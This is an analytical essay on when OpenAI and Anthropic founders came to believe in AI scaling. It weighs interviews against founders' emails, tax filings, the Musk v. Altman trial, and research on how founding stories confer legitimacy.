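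So "charitable" was a fair word when Sutskever called the 2014 slide the beginning of the scaling hypothesis. The slide stated the task claim in general terms, and he held the breadth claim at about the same time. But the slide lacked the predictable curve, and it assumed that someone would provide labels. News reports missed this distinction. Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024) described his team's idea from a decade before as scaling up data to "pre-train" AI systems. Pre-training means training a model on a very large, general dataset before adapting it to particular tasks, whereas the 2014 system learned from pairs of sentences and only translated.

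### When the age of scaling began

Sutskever's later account puts less weight on 2014. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 was an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", though he said the dates were approximate. Before the age of scaling, he said, people in machine learning tinkered and hoped for interesting results. Then came "Scaling laws, GPT-3, and suddenly everyone realized we should scale".

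In August 2015 he had said that everybody already knew to get more data and train a bigger network. The two statements are compatible because he was claiming different things. In 2015 he meant that a large network would do well on a task with labelled examples. In 2025 he meant that companies had found a pre-training recipe with reliable results, which he stressed gave them a "very low-risk way" to invest. That is close to the regularity claim. OpenAI did publish both its scaling laws and GPT-3 in 2020, although Baidu's researchers had already reported power laws for language models in 2017.

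In November 2024, The Decoder quoted Sutskever as telling Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that the field was now back in an age of discovery. A year later, he described most of the 2010s as an age of research. He may have used "the 2010s" loosely for the years up to ChatGPT, or been thinking of his own work from AlexNet onwards. Either way, within thirteen months he had dated the start of scaling to the 2010s, to his 2014 talk, and to about 2020.

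His view of what scaling could still achieve did change. Patel had interviewed him before, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI, and headed one part of that interview "New ideas are overrated". In 2025 Sutskever told him that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence, which he called an "age of research company", and a history in which research is due to take over again suits such a company.

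Even so, this change of view probably doesn't explain the change of dates. In December 2024, when Sutskever traced the scaling hypothesis to his own slide, he had already left OpenAI, and he said in the same talk that pre-training was reaching its limits. The different occasions are a better explanation. At a ceremony for a 2014 paper, he placed the start of the story in 2014, and when Patel asked what was left to scale, he talked about when the industry started scaling. Amodei's dates also vary with the question he is asked.

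Sutskever's 2025 remarks about the need for research are also less of a reversal than they sound. They are closer to his January 2015 essay, which listed unsolved problems, than the guarantee on the slide or the heading about new ideas would suggest.

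## OpenAI's early plans, emails and spending

In January 2015 Ilya Sutskever was confident that large neural networks would do well on many tasks, but he also listed problems that needed new ideas. That December he became research director of OpenAI, which had money to spend on large networks or the search for new ideas. OpenAI's plans, emails and financial accounts are a better test of its commitment to scaling than interviews are. They show that its leaders wanted far more computing power by the summer of 2017, and changed its corporate structure in March 2019 to pay for it. But in 2017 they still thought several key ideas were missing, and they hoped to find them largely by training programs to play games.

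### The billion-dollar announcement

OpenAI's founders announced the non-profit research company on 11 December 2015, in a statement that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces. The statement contains little about how they expected AI to advance. In a passage quoted by The Next Web, they wrote that existing systems had "impressive but narrow capabilities", that people would probably keep reducing their limitations, and that in the extreme case AI would match humans at virtually every intellectual task. The passage is consistent with expecting this to happen through scaling or through a long series of inventions.

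The founders also announced that donors had committed $1 billion, but Fortune (2015) reported that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and OpenAI's largest early donor, told Brockman they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. The $1 billion figure was therefore a response to competitors' spending and isn't evidence of how much computing power anyone thought AI would need. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, March 2024) puts the non-profit's actual donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

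The founders' emails from 2015 are mostly about recruiting people. When Altman proposed the project to Musk that May, he thought they could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers, and in June he suggested starting with seven to ten. On launch day Musk told the staff that hiring the best people mattered most. He also valued data, and had offered the new lab Tesla's sensor recordings that November, according to Techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a copy of The Verge's list of court exhibits. OpenAI's early spending also went mostly to people. Its tax filing for 2016 shows that it spent about $11 million, more than $7 million of it on staff, including $1.9 million for Sutskever.

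### Games and a robot hand

OpenAI's three best-known early projects depended on scale to very different degrees. Universe, the collection of practice games that Amodei worked on, came out in December 2016. It needed a great variety of data, but its main aim was to train an agent that could use what it had learned in one game to master another quickly, and nobody knew how to do that. Sutskever admitted in a June 2017 update to Musk that "we're not where we want to be" on the related problem of learning new games rapidly.

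The robotics project relied mainly on a new algorithm, HER (hindsight experience replay), which learns from a failed attempt by treating whatever the robot achieved as if it had been the goal. Sutskever told Musk that HER could quickly learn many simple robotics tasks that researchers had previously failed to solve, and he praised the invention as "non-obvious, simple, and effective". He expected a robot hand to manage at least one of three feats, such as solving a Rubik's cube, within six months. OpenAI's hand solved a Rubik's cube in October 2019, more than two years later.

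OpenAI's work on the video game Dota depended on scale most. Sutskever reported that each experiment used more than a thousand processor cores and that adding more improved the results, which is the task claim applied to compute. But he called the networks "extremely small". The extra processors let the program play far more games against itself, so OpenAI was increasing compute and data without making the network much larger, whereas GPT-3 relied on a far larger network.

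Sutskever told Musk that winning the full game, with five players on each side, would take experiments at least ten times larger, and didn't mention needing a new method. But a year later, when OpenAI described a system that played the team game using 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores, its researchers wrote that they, like most of the field, had believed such long games would require fundamentally new advances. They said they had underestimated existing algorithms. Sutskever may have been more optimistic than his colleagues. He also wanted Musk, a donor, to pay for chips, so he had no reason to dwell on their limits.

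### What the founders wrote about compute

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and sued in 2024. According to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million. OpenAI responded by publishing some of its founders' emails in its March 2024 post and, that December, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). Court filings disclosed others. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from both sources and marks where each came from. These are the most useful messages about compute, hardware and money, along with an entry from Brockman's private notes.

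| Date | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2016 | Sutskever | Key ideas are missing, and large clusters of computers matter less than top people |
| 16 September 2016 | Altman | Microsoft is offering $60 million of computing for $10 million, over three years |
| 12 June 2017 | Sutskever | OpenAI needs ten times as many graphics chips within one to two months |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | OpenAI should go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and AGI should cost less than $10 billion in hardware |
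| 28 August 2017 | Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI | Brockman and Sutskever want to raise well over $100 million, since a data centre alone would cost that |
| 6 November 2017 | Brockman, in his notes | OpenAI needs at most $150 million for 2018 |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman | OpenAI must build custom hardware and a massive data centre within three years |
| 31 January 2018 | Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla | Compute is necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient" |
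| 17 December 2018 | Altman | He is working on moving OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft |
| 26 December 2018 | Musk | OpenAI needs billions of dollars a year immediately |

Sutskever's email of February 2016 is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim. Musk had written that he was surprised researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could learn concepts. Sutskever replied that unsupervised learning, transfer of knowledge between tasks and lifelong learning were obstacles too, and that OpenAI was "doing pretty badly with language". He wrote that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. He was writing privately to the person most able to buy him computers, so he had a strong reason to make the case for them if he believed it.

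By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, a large change in sixteen months. He explained that until recently a large cluster had only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but researchers had now learned to combine hundreds of chips on a single experiment and make it a hundred times bigger in about the same time. Someone who cared only moderately about clusters in 2016 could reasonably have changed his mind because they had become more useful.

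The July email, headed "The business of building AGI", contains his full argument. He thought neural networks had always been the right approach but had needed modern hardware to work. He claimed that breakthroughs consistently came from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments and respond to faster ones by using a bigger model. Faster hardware therefore lets them make discoveries that were previously out of reach. He compared AI to physics, where no amount of cleverness makes up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

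But Sutskever wrote in the same email that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas". It didn't know how to build curious systems, or systems that could apply familiar concepts in unfamiliar situations. He expected that researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware. This differs from the sufficiency claim because people still had to invent the missing methods.

He predicted that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster every year for four or five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in all. He thought a single overnight experiment might produce AGI in as little as four years if researchers had the right algorithm. He expected them to find it within another two to four years, which suggested that AGI could arrive between 2023 and 2025. They would search for the algorithm in a competitive simulation with many agents, which is closer to Dota than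 to a language model.

Some of Sutskever's short-term predictions were badly wrong. He wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved" and AIs should consistently win programming competitions, and neither had happened by July 2020. His prediction of convincing chatbots held up better, because OpenAI had just released GPT-3 by then. He also said that by the end of August 2017 OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a neural network, which researchers still haven't done. He risked embarrassment by writing this down, so the email is good evidence of what he believed, but it also shows that he could be very confident and mistaken.

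In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had a credible path to AGI through self-play, in which agents improve by competing against one another, and that deep learning at the time had "a small but finite number of limitations". His list of recent breakthroughs included image generators, game players and translation systems but no general language model, although Radford's sentiment neuron had come out nine months earlier. In July 2017 Amodei had similarly described OpenAI's agenda as reinforcement learning across many environments.

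The email closest to the sufficiency claim came from Karpathy, a founding researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla in June 2017. He told Musk that compute, data and infrastructure drove progress, and that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He then argued that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla because it couldn't otherwise afford to compete with Google. He hedged with "possibly", but none of OpenAI's leaders went as far in the emails that are public.

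These messages contain little about language until December 2018. Even then, in an email to Musk, Altman mentioned it only after Dota and the robot hand. He reported fast progress on language and hoped that OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot the following year. OpenAI announced GPT-2 two months later. The published email has a redacted line in the middle of this passage, so Altman may have said more about his expectations for language.

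### Testing "early 2017"

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were among the five people who signed OpenAI's March 2024 post. They wrote that in early 2017 "we came to the realization that building AGI will require vast quantities ...". They said they then began calculating how much, and "all understood" that they would need billions of dollars a year.

The emails support mid-2017 more clearly than early 2017. OpenAI's December 2024 timeline repeats "early 2017", but the evidence under that heading dates from June and July. Sutskever introduced his June email as the first of several regular updates to Musk, so he and his colleagues may have reached their conclusion months earlier without writing to Musk about it. They might also be remembering a conversation in the spring. An error of three or four months would be smaller than the discrepancies in Amodei's dates.

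The two posts also give different reasons for the realisation. In March the founders said they had been trying to envision a path to AGI, and in December OpenAI credited progress on Dota. The June email fits the December version better, because Sutskever based his request for chips largely on what the Dota experiments needed. An account Zilis sent Musk in April 2018 also suggests that Dota changed people's minds. She wrote, based on a conversation with Altman, that the program's sharp improvement was making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

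The claim about money is partly right. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that hardware would cost at most $10 billion in total, though he expected annual spending to grow exponentially. Musk wrote "billions per year" in an email in December 2018. In notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He could still have expected OpenAI to need billions later, but in 2024 the founders described the need as more urgent than he thought it was in 2017.

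According to the same notes, Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard the larger figure, $10 billion. He doubted that OpenAI could raise the money, which doesn't contradict the claim that everyone agreed they needed it.

The lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to say that its founders discovered the cost of AGI in early 2017, whereas in interviews founders look better if they believed in scaling from the start. In its dispute with Musk, OpenAI had to explain why it began as a non-profit and then sought investors, so it helped if the discovery came after December 2015 but before the summer of 2017, when the founders and Musk discussed a for-profit company. This doesn't make the date false, and the 2016 email shows that Sutskever did change his mind. But the incentive explains why OpenAI was willing to publish an email in which its chief scientist had ranked computers below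 people.

### From chips to Microsoft's billion

OpenAI was buying computing power before it had this realisation. Musk asked Nvidia for an early unit of a new supercomputer in April 2016, and Altman described Microsoft's discount in an email that September. He explained that OpenAI had at first wanted only spare capacity, but "the team wanted more certainty" that it would be available. This shows that its researchers needed a reliable supply of chips, as any deep learning laboratory did.

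OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, according to its tax filing. That was a large share for a non-profit, but the amount was small compared with its ambitions. In July, Sutskever asked for 4,400 more chips, which would have cost up to $12 million to buy and, by his estimate, another $5–6 million to run over the following year. Even 5,000 chips would have been far fewer than the roughly 100,000 he thought Google Brain had.

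OpenAI's leaders then spent more than a year looking for ways to raise the money. They considered selling digital tokens in an initial coin offering, which they hoped could raise $10 billion, but gave up the idea in January 2018. By March, Altman was working on an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested. When OpenAI announced its "capped-profit" company a year later, the cap for the first investors was 100 times. In the draft Altman sent Musk on 6 March 2019, OpenAI expected to raise "many billions of dollars" for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion, which OpenAI planned to spend within five years. Spread evenly over five years, that is $200 million a year, about 25 times the 2017 cloud bill, though not all of it was for compute.

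OpenAI's change of legal structure in 2019 to raise money for computers is strong evidence that its leaders thought they needed computers, but weaker evidence that they were committed to scaling. Sutskever's 2017 plan made sense without any of the stronger claims about scaling, because he wanted the chips to search for new algorithms, and OpenAI could have raised the money in 2019 for the same reason. But the timing is also consistent with a stronger belief, since OpenAI had announced GPT-2 the month before, and Amodei says his group was starting to measure how language models improved with size.

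OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3 is much harder to explain without the regularity claim. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and nearly the same design, so training it would have been an odd way to look for new algorithms. OpenAI's researchers had by then measured their scaling laws, which gave them a reason to expect a larger model to perform better. On this evidence, OpenAI's leaders were planning around compute by mid-2017 and had reorganised the company to pay for it by March 2019. They committed to scaling language models at some point between GPT-2 and the GPT-3 paper of May 2020.

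### Altman and Brockman look back

Altman said in a November 2024 interview with Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, that the founders were sure before they started that bigger neural networks did better. He said they learned only a few years later how predictable the improvement was. He also described an almost religious belief that the improvement would not stop.

The first two parts of this account are believable, because they separate the task claim from the regularity claim, as few founders do, and because everyone in the field had seen AlexNet. Altman's emails from 2015 neither confirm nor contradict them. He wrote about people and governance, as a start-up investor planning a laboratory would have done whatever he thought about neural networks. The belief that improvement wouldn't stop is harder to find in the early records. Two months after the launch, Sutskever, OpenAI's research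 director, told Musk that he couldn't tell whether computers were too slow. Some people at OpenAI may have had a nearly religious faith in scale by then, but Sutskever's remark shows little sign of it.

Brockman has described being surprised by scaling. On the podcast Latent Space in August 2025, he recalled that OpenAI started the Dota project to develop new reinforcement learning methods, because everyone believed that the existing ones didn't scale. Two colleagues then asked whether anyone had tested this, and kept adding processors while the program kept improving. OpenAI's researchers described much the same change of mind in 2018, when they wrote about the team version of Dota. Brockman's account is therefore better supported than Altman's. It is also more believable because it makes him look less far-sighted.

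Altman and Brockman may be describing different beliefs. In 2015 a person could be sure that larger networks would recognise images more accurately and still think that reinforcement learning needed new algorithms. But a reader would date OpenAI's conviction to its founding from Altman's account alone, and to 2017 or 2018 from Brockman's.

Altman also explained the restructuring before any lawsuit. In October 2022, Musk complained about OpenAI's valuation and accused it of a "bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had seen no alternative, given the capital it needed. ChatGPT came out a month later, so its success can't have shaped his explanation. But he was trying to calm an angry former donor, and he didn't say when he had concluded that there was no alternative.

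### Competition, money and missing pages

OpenAI's leaders also had competitive reasons to want a great deal of money. In his July 2017 email Sutskever compared OpenAI's chips with those of Google Brain, Facebook and DeepMind, and proposed an "overwhelming hardware advantage". In January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google. The draft announcement of March 2019 gave the "exponential growth of compute investments in the field", which Amodei and Hernandez had measured in "AI and Compute", as a reason for raising money faster than planned. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, much of Musk's early testimony at the trial was about the search for enough funding to compete with Google and others. A laboratory that was unsure about scaling might still have matched its rivals' spending in case they were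 right.

Some of them also hoped to get rich. Fortune (2026) quotes a September 2017 note in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That same month, he and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. So their wish for a for-profit company isn't a simple measure of how much compute they thought AGI required.

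Musk and OpenAI each chose what to release. Musk's lawyers quoted short pieces of Brockman's notes, and OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts from the same entry, but left out a passage in the middle. Several of the published emails have whole paragraphs blacked out. None of the released messages contains a forecast of how a language model would improve with size, but the two sides were arguing about promises, control and profit, so a memo on language models would have been of little use to either.

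The trial didn't settle why the founders wanted the money. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Bloomberg Law described the dispute as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

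## Why origin stories matter for a company's legitimacy

Musk took OpenAI to court over what its founders had promised in 2015. How an AI company began also matters to investors, job applicants and officials, who often have to decide whether to trust the company before they can judge its results. A founder who foresaw the past decade of AI seems more likely to be right about what comes next, so founders benefit from saying they believed in scaling early, whether or not it is true.

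### What an early date adds

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by a society's norms and beliefs. He distinguished three kinds, based on why people accept the organisation.

A company has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it out of self-interest. Investors expect it to make them money, and customers expect its product to work. If the founders believed in scaling before most people did, investors may conclude that the founders have good judgement about where AI is going and will spend money on the right things.

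An organisation has moral legitimacy when people judge that it is doing what is right. Suchman counted legitimacy based on leaders' personal appeal as one kind of moral legitimacy, though he thought it tended not to last. A founder who saw powerful AI coming and started a company to make it safer has a better moral claim than one who noticed a profitable market after ChatGPT.

An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people accept it because its activities make sense to them or because they take it for granted. In 2021, a company with no product had to explain why it wanted hundreds of millions of dollars for computers. Scaling provided the explanation, because larger models get predictably better and cost more to train. It hardly matters here when a founder came to believe in scaling, since one who had learned about scaling laws the previous year could have given the same explanation.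 An early date helps mainly when a founder wants people to trust his judgement or his motives.

### Research on founding stories

In *Cultural Entrepreneurship* (2001), Lounsbury and Glynn argued that entrepreneurs use stories to obtain capital because a new venture has little else to show. The story has to make the venture seem distinctive enough to be worth backing but familiar enough to be acceptable. They proposed this as a theory and did not test it.

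In *Do the Stories They Tell Get Them the Money They Need?*, Martens, Jennings and Jennings (2007) tested statistically whether features of the narratives in high-technology firms' prospectuses were related to the firms' success in raising money. A prospectus is the document a company must give investors when it first sells shares to the public. Firms did better when the narrative gave them a clear identity, explained the reasoning behind their plans and connected the business to ideas investors already knew. These stories worked alongside factual information rather than replacing it.

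The study gives some support to the idea that investors respond to how a company explains itself, but it can't prove that the stories brought in the money. Better-run firms may write better prospectuses, and lawyers and bankers help with the writing. The study also tested whether a story was effective, not whether it was accurate.

Suddaby, Foster and Quinn Trank (2010), in *Rhetorical History as a Source of Competitive Advantage*, argued that managers can use their company's past to persuade people by choosing which events to emphasise and how to interpret them. They can do this without inventing anything. Amodei, for example, can begin his account with Baidu or with GPT-2, since both are real events. The theory explains why a company would keep telling a version that persuades people, however the founder first came to tell it.

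### Investors and recruits

Midha's 2023 conversation with Amodei shows how a story of foresight can make a strange request look sensible. Midha described a call he got about three years earlier from Amodei and Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder. When he asked what they needed to get going, they said about "$500". Midha thought this meant $500,000, but Amodei said he meant $500 million. A few minutes after telling this story, Midha asked Amodei why he had been so confident when others weren't.

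The anecdote works because listeners in September 2023 knew how things had turned out. In 2020, the same request could have come from a founder with extraordinary insight or a badly overconfident one. The listeners also had a decision to make. Midha described them as a room full of founders who wanted to know whether they could build on Anthropic's platform. The small print under the Amodei and Midha conversation warns that Andreessen Horowitz has not independently verified information from third parties, including companies it has invested in. The wording is standard, but readers should take it literally when the information is a founder's memory.

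Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, in a round led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $580 million in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* counts Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also backed the first round, among the effective altruists who supplied much of the early money. Sam Bankman-Fried provided $500 million of the April 2022 round through his cryptocurrency company FTX. These investors may have cared at least as much about Anthropic's plans for safety as about when its founders came to believe in scaling.

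Amodei's story suggests to recruits that newcomers can see what experts miss. Midha pointed out that four of the first seven co-founders had physics backgrounds and asked why. Amodei replied that talented generalists often outperform experienced people in a young, fast-moving field, where prior knowledge can even be a disadvantage. This is close to his account of himself at Baidu, and a physicist thinking of leaving academia would find it encouraging. He said Anthropic had statistics showing that hiring physicists worked, but he didn't give any.

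Promises about the future can matter more to recruits than stories about the past. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early staff and investors the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, and the critic complains that the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. If that is right, some people joined because of a promise that didn't hold, and an accurate account of 2014 would not have helped them.

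### Officials and courts

A record of correct forecasts can help a founder persuade governments to act. Amodei argued in a September 2026 essay that slowing AI development by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Officials can't yet check that forecast. They may give it more weight because he says he was right about scaling when experts weren't, although predicting models' capabilities is a different skill from predicting their dangers.

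Early concern about AI can also reduce support for a company. The New Indian Express reports that in September 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude, the US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Amodei had said in 2023 that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist. His attendance at MIRI's 2013 strategy meeting would reassure a safety researcher that his concern is genuine, but an official hostile to effective altruism would hold it against him.

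Plaintiffs may use a founder's claims of foresight against the company in court. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. What a company's leaders expected, and when, would be relevant to that allegation. If a founder has told podcasters that he knew by 2017 how far scaling would go, the plaintiffs could quote him. He could fairly answer that he expected capable models, not harmful ones, but this is less convincing from someone who also emphasises how early he worried about safety.

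### The case for building the technology

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* is the company's fullest explanation of why people worried about AI should build it. Anthropic published it on 8 March 2023, the month it released Claude. In a short history of its founders' ideas, Anthropic writes that a few of them saw in the mid-2010s that bigger systems reliably did better, and guessed that the total compute used in training might be the most important ingredient. In 2019 several future founders made the idea precise by developing scaling laws. The same team then led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because of those results.

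This version is more careful than most of Amodei's interviews. It separates an impression in the mid-2010s from a measured regularity in 2019, as the charitable reading of his dates requires, and it credits a group. Anthropic also recalls that in 2019 it seemed possible that progress would stall on any of five problems: combining text with images and other media, logical reasoning, speed of learning, applying skills to new tasks, and long-term memory. That doubt is hard to reconcile with a firm belief in the sufficiency claim at the time. However, this version mentions "the discovery of scaling laws" and omits the Baidu team that had published power laws in 2017.

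After the history comes the argument. Anthropic doesn't number its premises, but they can be set out like this.

| Premise | Grounds offered | Does it depend on when the founders noticed scaling? |
|---|---|---|
| AI could reach roughly human level within about ten years | Growth in compute, and scaling laws | No |
| Nobody knows how to make very powerful AI behave well | Existing failures, and the difficulty of checking a system more capable than its designers | No |
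| Important safety research needs the largest models | Some dangers may appear, and some safety methods work, only at large scale | No |
| A safety-minded organisation has to develop such models itself | Outside access is too limited for some kinds of research | No |
| Such an organisation can do this without adding more danger than it removes | A promise to balance the two carefully | Partly, because a good record is evidence of good judgement |

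Suppose the founders had first thought about scaling when they read the paper by Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020. The scaling law would be just as accurate, and the largest models just as useful for safety research. Anthropic acknowledges this in a footnote, where it describes the facts behind its forecast as "available to anyone". It claims that these facts support a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade.

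The footnote also shows where the founders' judgement comes in. Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and expected the compute used for the largest models to grow another thousandfold over the next five years. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, we can work out how much of the loss would remain after each increase:

250^(−0.050) ≈ 0.76 and 1000^(−0.050) ≈ 0.71

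The loss would fall by about 24% in the first case and 29% in the second. The law doesn't show that a 29% fall is enough for human-level ability. Anthropic wrote that a jump of this size "feels to many of us" as if it could be enough. It called this informed intuition and reported that most internal disagreement was about this step. Readers who can't check an intuition will reasonably ask whether the people who hold it have been right before.

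The founders' record does make their predictions a little more credible. If a team correctly expected GPT-3 to be much more capable than GPT-2, that is some reason to take its predictions about the next jump in capability seriously. Noticing in 2014 that bigger speech networks made fewer errors is a much weaker reason, because it required no judgement about general ability.

The premise about the company adding more danger than it removes depends on a different kind of judgement, since someone can be excellent at forecasting capabilities and bad at resisting commercial pressure. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, objects that it contains no real discussion of the incentives of founders, funders or employees, who would all face enormous pressure to speed up. He also asks how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. Amodei partly answered that question in an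 interview with *TIME*, quoted by Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026), when he said he hoped Anthropic's existence would cause other organisations to become more like it. But competitors can copy its products as well as its safety practices. Anthropic did concede in "Core Views" that working on AI might have biased its view of how fast progress would be, but this addresses only part of Matuschak's concern.

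An early date also weakens the moral case in one respect. If the founders understood by 2017 where scaling would lead, they trained GPT-3 knowing that it might speed up the race they now warn about. Someone who understood this only in 2020 could say he hadn't known. In another footnote, Anthropic gives a second reason for training GPT-3, that AI able to read and write would be easier to train to engage with human values. This agrees with what Amodei told Kantrowitz about alignment research, and it makes the decision easier to defend. But founders who get credit for foreseeing where scaling would lead also bear responsibility for the consequences.

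### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The company's most prominent statements to investors about its origins concern its purpose. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its website for the share offering displays a passage from the founders' letter about what AI could do for science, economic growth and medicine.

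Amodei's message on the day of the listing was similar. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said the founders believed that the most powerful technology of the time should be built to benefit humankind. He also spoke about his father, who died of a disease that later became curable. In interviews about scaling, he usually begins with an experiment or a model. Here he was telling new shareholders why the company exists, which a discovery about speech recognition would have done little to explain.

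*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws ten main lessons from the filing, none of them about when the founders came to believe in scaling. Mowshowitz does complain that Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Lounsbury and Glynn would have recognised the problem. Anthropic told investors that its approach differs from that of a typical company, but potential shareholders also want evidence that it will behave like one.

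By 2026 investors had much better evidence than the founders' memories. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. An investor who had never heard of Baidu's speech laboratory could see from those figures that customers wanted the product. The company sold $81.3 billion of shares, and a story about 2014 probably made little difference to the sale. Stories of foresight probably mattered more in 2021, when Anthropic had no revenue to report.

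Trust in the founders still matters to shareholders because of how Anthropic is governed. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary question. A separate trust of people with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. Anyone who buys ordinary shares accepts that a small group will keep a great deal of control for years, and a reputation for foresight makes that easier to accept. The founders also had money at stake in the listing, since each planned to sell shares worth about $250 million.

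Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false statement in a company's prospectus if the statement is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An invented revenue figure would clearly be material, but a chief executive's mistake about the year of GPT-1 almost certainly wouldn't be. In a 2015 case about the company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

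Legal risk should therefore make a prospectus more reliable about money and contracts than a podcast is. It does less to correct a founder's account of what he believed in his first job, though it does encourage lawyers to leave the account out. Regulators don't check the account either. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

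OpenAI had no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June and was expected to list by early 2027, after Altman said in September that it would not go public that year. When the filing is published, it will be worth checking whether OpenAI still dates its realisation about compute to early 2017, because that date was useful in the lawsuit, and new shareholders will care less about the lawsuit than about the company's need for money.

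### Useful stories can be true

A motive to tell a story is weak evidence that the story is false. Anthropic would gain from saying that its founders measured scaling laws before they left OpenAI, and the claim is true. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who are listed first and second on the 2020 paper, co-founded Anthropic. A founder who really believed in scaling early would have the same reasons to mention it in interviews as one who exaggerated.

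A founder's motive matters more when no record supports the claim. But founders also say things that don't serve them. Amodei told Midha that he was surprised when GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, and that everyone, himself included, tends to underestimate what scaling will do. The second remark still serves him, because investors have another reason to invest if even the optimists were too cautious. The first is easier to believe, because surprise is awkward for someone claiming to have foreseen everything.

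### One person's insight and a team's work

Press accounts of Anthropic often credit one person with a group's work. The New Indian Express says Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team and a team studying scaling laws. He did have a senior role, but the scaling-law paper credits him with guidance and lists Kaplan and McCandlish first among its ten authors. Financial Express names all seven founders but centres its story on Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

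Amodei often shares the credit himself. Contrary Research quotes him describing "a group of us within OpenAI" who, after GPT-2 and GPT-3, believed that models would keep improving with more compute and would also need work on safety. He adds that they trusted one another and wanted to work together. Journalists drop the group because a profile needs a single subject, and because people tend to explain success by leadership. *The Romance of Leadership* (Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich, 1985) found that people gave leaders more of the credit or blame when an organisation's results were extreme, as Anthropic's have been, than when they were ordinary.

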